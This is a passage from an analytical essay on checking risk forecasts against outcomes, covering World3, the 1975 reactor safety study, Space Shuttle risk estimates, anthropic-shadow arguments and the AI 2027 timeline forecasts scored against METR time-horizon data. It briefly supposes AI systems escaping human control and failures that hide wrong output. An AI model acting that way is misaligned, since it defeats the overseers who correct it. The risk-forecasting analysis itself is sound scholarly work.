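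Forecasters can avoid this problem by making their forecasts conditional, for example on people continuing to have as many contacts as they do now. Such a forecast isn't wrong if people become more careful, but nobody can score it directly unless the condition holds. The Hub asked its teams for unconditional forecasts that allowed for every possible change, yet only seven of the 28 models explicitly assumed that people's behaviour would change. Nobody can tell from its records how much the forecasts affected deaths, because nobody observed the same weeks without the forecasts.

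In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas described a related problem, now called the Lucas critique. A model fitted to past data reflects how people behaved under the policies of the time, so its parameters may change when the policy does. Suppose that unemployment is 5% when inflation is as high as people expect, and half a point lower for every point of unexpected inflation. While people expect 2% inflation, unemployment is 4% in years when inflation reaches 4%. A model fitted to those years implies that the government can keep unemployment at 4% by keeping inflation at 4%. But if the government tries this, people come to expect 4% inflation and unemployment returns to 5%. No number of quarterly tests under the old policy would have revealed the mistake. Lucas wanted economists to build their models on things that policy doesn't change, such as people's preferences and the available technology,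 but this helps only if economists can identify and measure those things correctly.

### World3 and The Limits to Growth

World3, the computer model behind the 1972 bestseller *The Limits to Growth*, simulates the world's population, industry, food, resources and pollution. According to the book, as summarised in the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021), food supplies, living standards and eventually population would fall sharply before 2100 if humanity kept pursuing growth without regard for the environment.

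The economist William Nordhaus attacked this kind of modelling in a 1973 paper, *World Dynamics: Measurement without Data*. His direct target was an earlier model by Jay Forrester, whose work was the basis for World3. Ugo Bardi, who defends the modellers, thinks Nordhaus was attacking both models. Nordhaus objected that the modellers had relied on what seemed plausible instead of estimating relationships from data. But in an interview in *Debate sobre el crecimiento*, he said their real contribution was to put into explicit numbers what people had grasped only as an impression. Forrester and two colleagues replied in *The debate on World dynamics* (1974).

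Later data give some apparent support to World3. *Update to limits to growth* (Herrington, 2021) compared several of the model's scenarios with what had happened since. In the two that fitted best, growth stops within about a decade and then reverses, but only one ends in collapse, caused by pollution. Graham Turner's earlier comparisons, which Herrington was updating, had found the closest match with a collapse scenario. The scenario with the smallest declines fitted worst in Herrington's comparison, but the differences between the scenarios were mostly small.

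The differences are small because the scenarios mostly diverge later. Suppose an economy depends on a resource whose use grows by 3% a year until it runs out. If the stock equals 100 years of use at today's rate, it will last about 47 years. If the stock is twice as large, it will last about 66 years. Output is the same in both cases for the first 47 years, so even perfect economic data could not show which stock is real, though a geological survey might. Similarly, a good match between World3 and the past 50 years is some evidence that the model describes growth correctly, but hardly any evidence about the collapse. It doesn't refute Nordhaus's criticism either, since a model with badly chosen relationships could also produce 50 years of growth.

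*Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, 2023) adjusted the parameters of a 2005 version of World3 to match the data better. The new version still overshoots and collapses, but most of the peaks are higher and come a few years later. This shows that the collapse doesn't depend on the original parameter values. But the recalibration is not an independent test, and the equations that produce the collapse stayed the same.

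A real test of World3 is close, because its predicted decline in industrial output begins in the mid-2020s and its predicted decline in population in the mid-2030s, according to the website Resilience. If industrial output keeps growing until the late 2030s, this will count heavily against even the recalibrated version, unless someone recalibrates it again first. The book's defenders could still say that the world avoided collapse by heeding its warning. A decline in industrial output would be harder to interpret, because a war or a financial crisis could also cause one.

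### What frequent testing buys

Frequent testing lets people use a model without understanding its parameters, as long as the next case resembles those already scored. When the cases change, the model may still fail, but frequent testing reveals the failure quickly. In some waves, fewer than 80% of outcomes fell inside the Hub ensemble's 95% ranges. A hospital planner could see this within weeks and allow for a wider range, whereas World3's users have had to wait half a century for similar evidence.

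Testing many places at once can also provide evidence about rare events. A once-in-a-century heatwave has only about a 10% chance of reaching a particular town during ten years of daily scoring. Zhang and colleagues found so many heat records in one year because they searched the world's entire land surface, although many of the records must have come from the same heatwaves. Epidemic forecasters could compare 50 states, but the states went through much the same waves. World3 can be tested on only one world economy, and the same limit applies to estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe.

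When the event of interest has never happened, modellers can still use Sun's method by removing the worst cases on record, refitting the model to the milder ones, and checking whether it predicts the removed cases. Klemeš's similar test calibrates a river model on wet years and tries it on dry ones. If the model fails, nobody should rely on it for anything worse than the cases it was fitted to. If it passes, there is some reason to trust it beyond the full record, but only about as far as the removed cases were beyond the milder ones, and only for events that the same processes cause.

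## Do risk estimates built from parts match the accident record?

Reactor meltdowns and spacecraft losses are too rare for forecasts of them to be checked daily, as weather forecasts are. Engineers estimate the probability of such accidents by combining the probabilities of smaller failures, many of which happen often enough to count. The world's reactors have now run long enough, and the Space Shuttle flew often enough, that we can compare two well-known sets of estimates with the accidents that followed.

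### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission began the first full study of this kind. An official named Hanauer had agreed to it but wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?", according to the American Nuclear Society. Norman Rasmussen of MIT directed the work, which took 60 people three years. The result was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually known by its document number, WASH-1400.

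Rasmussen's team had too little operating history to estimate the risk of a meltdown by counting past ones. American reactors of the type they were studying had run for only about 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year), and none had melted down. The team instead used event trees and fault trees to trace thousands of paths from a first failure, such as a burst pipe, to a melted core. They estimated how likely each path was from data on pumps, valves and operators' mistakes.

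The Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. For the 100 reactors that the United States expected to have by 1980, that meant an average of one melt every 200 years. The study's summary put the uncertainty in the accident probabilities at roughly a factor of five either way. According to the summary, nobody could prove the list of accidents complete, but the team was unlikely to have overlooked one that would significantly change the overall risk.

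In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, a review panel (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) called the study's method sound but its error bounds "greatly understated". The panel found that the data were often thin, some of the statistical methods were wrong, and the study team had no adequate way to estimate common-cause failures, in which one event disables several safeguards at once. It was also unconvinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added as little risk as the study claimed.

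The panel could not say whether 1 in 20,000 was too high or too low. Rasmussen's team had often chosen cautious values and had not accounted for operators' ability to improvise. At the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975, a fire knocked out much of the emergency cooling equipment, but the staff kept the core cool by other means.

The Commission then said it no longer considered the study's overall risk figure reliable, according to WISE International, an anti-nuclear campaign group. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* agreed that the error bars were too narrow, by a factor of 13, but argued that the study's average estimate was most likely 12 times too high.

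### Counting core melts

*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) counted three core-melt accidents at commercial reactors: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Reactors worldwide had operated for about 15,000 reactor-years by then, so the rate was about one accident per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the 1975 estimate. Other ways of counting give different rates.

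| Basis for the count | Number | Reactor-years | Rate | Multiple of the 1975 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents worldwide | 3 | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 4 |
| Melted cores worldwide | 5 | 15,000 | 1 in 3,000 | 7 |
| Accidents up to and including Chernobyl | 2 | 4,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 10 |
| Accidents from risks that analysts already knew | 1 | 15,000 | 1 in 15,000 | 1.3 |

The second row counts the three core meltdowns at Fukushima separately. That is the right count for the average risk per reactor, but the meltdowns were not independent, because the same tsunami caused all three. The third row shows the risk in the early years, when reactors were probably less safe, but the period it covers ends soon after an accident, which exaggerates the rate.

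The last row follows Benjamin and colleagues, who class only Fukushima as a known risk, and even that is debatable. Three Mile Island became a core melt mainly because the control room lacked adequate instruments, which the 1975 study had not allowed for. At Chernobyl, operators took harmful actions of a kind that risk analyses of the time did not cover. Excluding these two accidents makes the study look accurate, but people who live near a reactor care about the total risk.

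People also dispute whether Chernobyl belongs in the comparison, since its reactor was a Soviet design and the study covered only the two types of water-cooled reactor in use in the United States. American reactors had one core melt in roughly 4,000 reactor-years. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one melt in that time would be about 18%, so the American record alone is consistent with the study. Including partial melts at early experimental plants, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966, would raise the rate.

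Three accidents are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval from the worldwide figures runs from 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,700. The 1975 estimate was probably too low, but the observed rate of 1 in 5,000 is within the factor of five that the team allowed. The record is much harder to reconcile with the claim that the study was 12 times too pessimistic. Applied to core melts, that claim implies a rate of 1 in 240,000, which would make the probability of three or more accidents in 15,000 reactor-years about 1 in 26,000.

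The study did better at showing which kinds of accident mattered. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks, human errors and events that force a reactor to shut down contributed much of the risk. Lewis's panel complained in September 1978 that the Commission's priorities didn't reflect this. Six months later, a shutdown at Three Mile Island led to a small leak through a stuck valve. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling.

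### The Space Shuttle

The Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart during its launch in January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight. The physicist Richard Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official inquiry, that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, and its managers at 1 in 100,000. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose only one.

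NASA lost a second Shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003 and retired the fleet in 2011 after 135 flights. The table shows how well four estimates fit that record of two losses, assuming the risk was the same on every flight.

| Estimate | Chance of loss per flight | Expected losses in 135 flights | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers, before *Challenger* | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | 1 in a million |
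| Engineers, before *Challenger* | 1 in 100 | 1.4 | 39% |
| NASA assessment, 1998 | 1 in 234 | 0.6 | 11% |
| NASA assessment, 2009 | 1 in 85 | 1.6 | 47% |

The managers did not build their figure from estimates for individual parts, so it is not a fair test of that method. NASA had distrusted such estimates since a General Electric study gave a Moon landing and safe return less than a 5% chance of success, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster*. Six of the seven attempts to land on the Moon succeeded, and all seven crews came home, so the study's figure was far too pessimistic for the missions that flew. For the Shuttle, officials preferred "engineering judgment" and argued that because it carried people, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant the chance was close to 1 or ought to be.

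Counting past failures worked much better. NASA's range safety officer had found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets, and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100.

The 2009 figure comes from *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, in which Hamlin, Canga and colleagues gave a range of 1 in 59 to 1 in 123. They noted that their result agreed well with the two losses in 129 flights up to that point. But the model already included what NASA had learned from both accidents, so this was closer to a hindcast than a test. The 1998 assessment had a fairer test because it came before the loss of *Columbia*, and its estimate now looks too low.

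*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) later used the model to estimate the risk of earlier flights, and put it at 1 in 12 for the first flight and about 1 in 10 by the time of *Challenger*. According to Benjamin and colleagues, even a detailed assessment just before *Challenger* would have found only about a fifth of that risk, or roughly 1 in 50, because it would have underestimated the dangers that the two accidents later revealed.

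Estimates made in hindsight may also exaggerate the risk. At 1 in 10 per flight, NASA would have had only an 8% chance of completing the first 24 flights without a loss, so the true risk may well have been lower. But it was clearly far above the official figure of 1 in 100,000, and people could have known this, because NASA's own engineers and the record of earlier rockets had both pointed to a risk at least a thousand times higher. The Shuttle's programme manager nevertheless says of the real risk, in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011), that "there was no way to know at the time".

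### Common causes, people and missing scenarios

The two sets of estimates had similar gaps. Suppose a reactor has two pumps, and each fails once in every 1,000 times operators need it. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in a million times. But if one in 100 of each pump's failures comes from a flood that disables both, they fail together about 11 times in a million. At Fukushima, the tsunami disabled backup power for several reactors. Each joint in the Shuttle's boosters had a backup rubber seal, called an O-ring, behind the main one, but the cold at *Challenger*'s launch stiffened both.

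Human action is harder to model because it can make an accident either worse or better. Operators at Three Mile Island turned a manageable fault into a core melt, while operators at Browns Ferry prevented a core melt. People also change the rules that a risk model treats as fixed. Feynman found that NASA's standards had gradually slipped because officials took each successful flight with a known fault as a reason to accept the fault next time.

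The seals show how this happened. The *JSC Safety and Mission Assurance Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report* (Johnson, 2012) lists problems with gas getting past them on 14 of the 24 flights before *Challenger*. On one flight, hot gas eroded a seal by a third of its radius. In an experiment, a seal had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials said they had a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the designers had not expected any erosion, so there was no safety factor.

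NASA also had a mathematical model of the erosion, in which damage grew as the 0.58 power of the heat. Engineers had chosen that exponent to fit the data, yet some data points were still twice or half as high as the curve. Feynman had little against the model itself, but he objected to believing its answer, because NASA was using a tuned model to reassure itself about launches under conditions that nobody understood.

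There were also visible warnings before the loss of *Columbia*, which was caused by foam from the fuel tank damaging the wing. Debris had damaged the heat shield on many earlier flights. Around the time of the 1998 assessment, a change in how NASA applied the foam sharply increased the number of debris strikes, which raised the total risk by about 80%, according to Benjamin and colleagues. A risk estimate can therefore go out of date even if it was right when it was made.

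### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, proposed a way to allow for such mistakes. A risk report gives the probability of a catastrophe if its argument is sound, but the reader needs the probability whether or not it is sound:

total risk = (risk if sound × chance it is sound) + (risk if flawed × chance it is flawed)

Suppose a report calculates a risk of one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument has a serious flaw, and that the risk would be one in a thousand if it did. Then

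total risk = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so a more precise calculation in the report would hardly change the total.

Allowing a one-in-a-thousand chance of error is reasonable. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in the top journals. Experts also make mistakes when the stakes are high. In 1954, American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because of a reaction involving one form of lithium that their model had left out, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

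The formula matters most for tiny probabilities. Suppose there was a 1% chance that the 1975 reactor study was badly flawed, and that the risk of a core melt was 1 in 1,000 if it was. The total risk would rise only from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 17,000. But if a NASA manager had allowed a 10% chance that the estimate of 1 in 100,000 was wrong, and had used the 1 in 25 failure rate of past rockets in that case, the total would have been 1 in 250.

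Ord and colleagues developed the idea for particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. One analysis put that risk at less than 2 in a billion per year of operation for a collider at Brookhaven in New York State. Its argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error in each step would give a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere, more than a million times the calculated risk. A physicist mentioned a probability below 10^−40 for the larger collider at CERN, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), but no human argument is reliable enough to support a number that small.

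Ord and colleagues agree that errors can also make a risk look too high, but point out that a calculated risk close to zero can't be much too high. They also respond to the objection that no risk could ever count as negligible, since every argument might be flawed. They say that independent arguments help. The safety case for CERN used three in sequence, so a disaster would require all three to fail.

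A bigger difficulty is estimating the risk if the argument is flawed, which Ord and colleagues admit is the hardest number to estimate. In the example, changing this number from one in a thousand to one in a million gives a total risk of 2 in a billion, close to the report's own figure. The formula shows that a calculated risk of one in a billion is not enough to establish the total risk, but estimating that total still depends on judgement.

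### How much a quiet record can prove

Another way to check a very low estimate is to wait and see whether anything happens. If a catastrophe has the same probability p every year, the chance of n quiet years in a row is (1 − p)^n. To rule out an annual risk of 1% with 95% confidence, this chance has to fall to 5%:

0.99^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298 years

To rule out a given annual risk, you need about 3 divided by that risk in years without an accident. For a risk of 0.1% a year, that is about 3,000 years.

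Engineers can gather evidence faster by running many machines at once, but the two industries still had little of it. The 200 reactor-years without a major accident before 1975 could rule out only risks above about 1 in 67 a year. NASA's 24 successful flights before *Challenger* could rule out only risks above about 12% per flight, so they were compatible even with the later estimate of 1 in 10. Treating them as evidence for a risk of 1 in 100,000 was a mistake, because that is about four orders of magnitude lower than the flights could support.

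Years without a catastrophe are still some evidence that the risk is low. Suppose you think it equally likely that the annual risk of some catastrophe is 1% or 0.01%. After ten years without one, the probability that the risk is 1% falls from 50% to 47.5%, and after 298 years it falls to about 5%. This assumes that the risk stays constant. If it rises as a technology becomes more powerful, the early years provide little evidence about the risk in later ones.

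### Survivors cannot observe their own extinction

The lack of past accidents may be even weaker evidence of safety when the accident in question would kill everyone. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in 2010 that people can observe only a history that allowed them to exist. They called the resulting gap in the record an "anthropic shadow".

Suppose that 10% of planets like ours suffer a huge asteroid impact during some period, and that intelligent life later appears on a tenth of those planets and on every planet that wasn't hit. Of every 1,000 planets, 910 would then have observers, made up of the 900 that weren't hit and 10 that were. Only 1.1% of the planets with observers would have an impact in their past, so a typical observer would underestimate how often impacts happen by a factor of about nine. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) uses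 a similar toy model to define an "anthropic overconfidence parameter".

The collider analyses overlooked this effect. One of their reassurances was that high-energy cosmic rays have struck the Earth for billions of years without destroying it, but nobody would be here to notice if they had. Ord and colleagues note that the Brookhaven collider had been running for five years by the time Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out.

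Tegmark and Bostrom's *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* derives a limit on the frequency of such disasters that avoids the bias. If these disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, because few late-forming planets would last long enough to produce observers. The Earth formed fairly late, so they are probably rare. For disasters caused by colliders, the limit is below one in a trillion per year, although it relies on a model of how planets form, which could also be wrong.

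A broader reply is that survival is still evidence despite the bias. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces fifty marksmen and finds that they have all missed. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he would still be right to suspect that they missed on purpose, because his survival is far more likely if they did. By the same reasoning, a long human history is more likely if the natural risk of extinction is low. Philosophers still disagree about when this reasoning is valid. But the bias affects only the record of events that would have left nobody to study them, so researchers can still use evidence from smaller disasters, near misses and craters on the Moon.

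### Using these methods for AI

The anthropic shadow makes little practical difference for AI, because the record is too short to prove much anyway. Four years without a catastrophe rule out only an annual risk above about 53%, and AI systems have changed greatly in that time.

Analysts of AI risk also have less data to build an estimate from than Rasmussen's team, which had records of how often pumps and valves fail. Jackson and colleagues point out that this kind of risk assessment assumes analysts can largely specify in advance how a system will fail. This is hard to do for AI systems, because they have general abilities and work in open-ended settings, nobody fully understands how they reach their decisions, and some of their failures hide that the output is wrong.

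*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that this is only a difference of degree, since NASA's engineers had no large trials of the Shuttle either, and decision-makers often have to rely on rough expert judgement. Both points are true, but the engineers could count failures in thousands of earlier rocket flights and inspect damaged seals, and nothing comparable exists for an AI system that escapes human control.

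Where data are lacking, Lewis's panel recommended using the trees to map how accidents could unfold, and stating the limits of knowledge "without pressure to quantify" beyond setting bounds. The reactor record supports using the trees this way, because the 1975 study identified the right kinds of accident even though its overall figure was probably too low. An AI risk model might likewise show which safeguards share a weakness, whether or not its total is believable.

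If analysts do give a total, the accident record is a reason to add a margin for risks they have missed. Early Atlas rockets failed about three times as often as their known risks implied, and early Soyuz and Molniya rockets about ten times as often. For Delta, which grew out of an existing rocket, the gap was negligible. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that when people build new technology under extreme time pressure and well beyond past experience, the unknown risks may be up to nine times the known ones. A calculated risk of 1% could then mean a true risk of up to 10%. Their figures come mostly from rockets, though, and nobody knows whether they apply to AI.

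For larger estimates, allowing for a possible flaw in the argument can raise or lower the total. Suppose someone thinks the argument behind Carlsmith's 5% estimate has a 50% chance of being sound. Their total is about 2.6% if they put the risk at 0.1% when the argument is unsound, and 17.5% if they put it at 30%. Evidence about Carlsmith's assumptions might help them choose between these figures, but checking the arithmetic would not.

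Engineers also corrected their estimates largely in response to accidents. Hamlin found that the Shuttle's risk barely fell over its first 25 flights and fell significantly only after major events such as the two losses. AI developers can learn from smaller failures in the same way if they treat them as warnings, as NASA failed to do with the eroded seals. But this will help prevent a catastrophe only if the smaller failures have the same causes as the catastrophe would.

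## Can forecasts of AI risk be checked early?

It will be decades before anyone can score Carlsmith's estimate of the risk by 2070. But people who worry about an AI catastrophe usually expect AI to improve quickly over the next few years, and we can score those forecasts now. The results are evidence about the catastrophe forecast if the same assumptions led to both forecasts and people with other assumptions predicted different progress. If the forecaster reached the two forecasts separately, a good record on AI progress may be no more relevant than a good record on elections.

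The best-known early forecast is in AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the story, AI becomes superintelligent in 2027, and whether it then kills everyone depends on what governments do. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, thought 2027 was the most likely year, but his median was 2028 and his co-authors expected it later.

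### The curve behind the date

AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) predicts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning a system that can do any coding task the leading company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two methods extends a trend found by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR records how long people take to finish a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI systems. A system's 80% time horizon measures how hard a task it can do with 80% reliability. If the horizon is one hour, the system succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take people an hour, however long the system itself spends on them.

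In early 2025 the best 80% horizon was about 15 minutes. Of the two main forecasters, Nikola Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 1.5 months, and Eli Lifland thought it would need 10 years. Each gave roughly a 40% probability that the horizon would keep doubling at a steady rate, and about the same probability that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last.

Let T0 be the length of the first doubling and a the reduction each time, here 0.1. Then n doublings take

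T0 × (1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + … + (1 − a)^(n − 1)) = (T0/a) × (1 − (1 − a)^n)

The horizon after n doublings is its starting value H0 times 2^n. Setting the time above equal to t and solving for n gives

H(t) = H0 × (1 − at/T0)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − a))

With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon after t months is 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58). As t approaches 45, the term in brackets approaches zero and the horizon grows without limit.

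| Months from the start | Doubling every 4.5 months | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 5 working years |
| 44 | 220 hours | 9 million working years |
| 45 | 256 hours | infinite |

The curve becomes infinite after 45 months whatever its starting value. If it started at 15 nanoseconds, it would take 44 months to reach 15 minutes and become infinite a month later. The forecasters' thresholds also matter little. Lifland's is 80 times Jurkovic's, but the accelerating curve reaches it only 8 months later, after 37 months instead of 29. Steady doubling would reach Jurkovic's threshold after 45 months and Lifland's after 73. The date depends mostly on T0 and a. If a were 5%, the curve would become infinite after 90 months, and if it were 15%, after 30. The original simulation varied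 T0 but fixed a at 10% in every run.

The forecasters needed a reason to choose this curve, even though they needed it only until it reached their thresholds. A curve can be useful over a short range even if it gives absurd values further out.

### Six curves for the same data

In June 2025, the computational physicist titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, which fitted two curves to METR's data on AI time horizons (the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people). The data had only 11 points, and each curve had three adjustable numbers. The two curves fit almost equally well. The first, a refitted version of the AI 2027 formula, gives an infinite horizon by 2030. The second, whose growth speeds up more gently, gives a horizon of only a few months in 2030.

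titotal then drew six curves that somebody could defend with a plausible story about which data to trust. These are the dates when they reach the two thresholds.

| Story | 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 years (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling is 20% faster | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's accelerating curve, with Jurkovic's median values | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| The faster growth of 2024–25 continues steadily | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
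| Growth speeds up gently | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress levels off at 10 hours | never | never |

The second row is earlier than the formula alone would give because the model also assumes that AI speeds up AI research, which makes even its "exponential" curve faster than exponential. titotal ran this part of the model backwards and found that it implied progress in 2025 was already about two thirds faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3–30%. The forecasters could have run this hindcast before publishing.

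They preferred their second method, which first estimates when AI will match the best people on a set of research tasks called RE-Bench. The write-up showed a curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores, but titotal found that the simulation didn't use it. Instead, each forecaster entered a range of dates by hand. The method then adds about two years, also by judgement, for further steps such as working on larger programs. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, by a forecasting company that had contributed its own estimates, accepted the first stage as common ground and argued about the later ones.

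titotal also found that a graph the team had shared widely did not come from the model. Its caption said that each doubling gets 15% easier, where the model used 10%. Team members had plotted new AI systems on the graph and called the match weak evidence for the forecast. A match with a curve that the model didn't produce is no evidence for the model at all.

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 reward, dropped one of their arguments and agreed that the graph was misleading, but they did not accept that the criticisms overturned their conclusion. They said that nobody has data on some of the most important factors, so a forecaster can only estimate them or leave them out. They admitted that their choice of accelerating curve was fairly arbitrary, but thought acceleration itself was plausible because going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks seems much easier than going from one-day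 tasks to ten-day tasks. Without this built-in acceleration, their revised model still gave more than a 10% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027.

This is a good defence of making the estimate, since leaving out a factor amounts to assuming that it has no effect. But it doesn't address titotal's main point. If curves that reach the threshold in 2026, in 2035 or never fit the data about equally well, the date comes mainly from the forecasters' judgement, and readers should give it the weight they would give that judgement without the simulation.

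### What METR has measured since

The next table starts each curve at 15 minutes in April 2025 and leaves out any extra speed-up from AI research. METR's result for GPT-5 in August 2025 comes from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), and the April 2026 figure comes from *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

| | August 2025 | April 2026 | December 2026 |
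|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 22 minutes | 49 minutes | 1.8 hours |
| Doubling every 4.5 months | 28 minutes | 1.6 hours | 5.4 hours |
| First doubling 4.5 months, each 10% faster | 28 minutes | 1.9 hours | 12 hours |
| Measured by METR | 25 minutes | about 3 hours | |

Todd had forecast about 6 hours for the end of 2026, and in October he thought that was on track.

METR's old long-run trend, a doubling about every seven months, was clearly too slow. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had already estimated that the doubling time fell from about 210 days historically to 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. The model with Jurkovic's median values was much too fast, predicting a horizon of 1.5 months by mid-2026. But a year of measurements gave almost no evidence on whether each doubling is shorter than the last. In April 2026 the two faster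 curves differed by only about 20%, and a slightly shorter first doubling would have brought either up to 3 hours. They differ by a factor of two by the end of 2026, so the test is only now becoming informative.

People drew conclusions too early. After the GPT-5 result, one commenter on tdo's post called its 25-minute horizon strong evidence against the accelerating curve, because the team's graph showed 4 hours by the end of 2025. The graph's forecast was too early by at least four months, but the horizon grew about sevenfold within eight months of that comment.

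A more serious problem is that the tasks may not represent the work that matters. METR can automatically score only tasks where success is easy to define, and these are also the easiest tasks for developers to train AI systems on. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's updated measurements in November, with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the systems were weaker at work that required judgement. METR asked the systems to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

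Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the forecasts with data on how OpenAI's own staff use AI. From June to October 2026, the length of real work tasks that AI could complete with 80% success inside the company grew far more slowly than either AI 2027 or an extension of METR's time-horizon trend would imply. The data cover a short period and one company, but they suggest that METR's horizon could stay on the forecast curve even if the automation of coding at a leading company, which the curve was meant to predict, came later than forecast.

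### A better date than model

The AI Futures Project has changed its model several times. Its *AI Futures Model*, released in December 2025, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model did, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before then. Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder", a system that the leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers, was then late 2029. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved it to mid-2028, and by August it was November 2027.

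Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded much of titotal's case in their August report, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They wrote that the time-horizon method has "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need and people disagree strongly about how much the trend accelerates. They now preferred to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. The simple version assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the forecast for an automated coder is May 2028.

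This model is much easier to work with than the old one because it doesn't become infinite at any date. But it still depends on a starting value for AI uplift that nobody has measured well. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated 4. With Kokotajlo's other two numbers unchanged, lowering the uplift from 4 to 1.04 moves the forecast from September 2027 to spring 2030.

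In August the team also found that its three methods, based on time horizons, uplift and company revenue, gave similar dates, which it found somewhat encouraging. Kokotajlo chose his own parameters for all three, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, although he says he didn't work out the answers in advance. His colleagues' forecasts were also far less certain. Lifland's, for example, had a median of January 2030 and an 80% range from June 2027 to October 2070.

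Three months later, the model could be tested out of sample. METR researchers who had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic estimated that the company's AI progress was about twice as fast as before, and that AI itself caused most of the increase. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) translated this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November. They now all think that a "superhuman AI researcher", which would make a company's human researchers unnecessary, will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

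To get new dates, the team kept only the model runs that matched the 1.7. The median date for the superhuman researcher in these runs was February 2027. When the team also required an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates got later. Beven filters runs of river models the same way, and in both cases the method works only if the model's structure is roughly right. The small number of matching runs is a reason to doubt that it is right here. The team looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion. Its simpler extrapolations, which don't depend on the filtered runs, mostly gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

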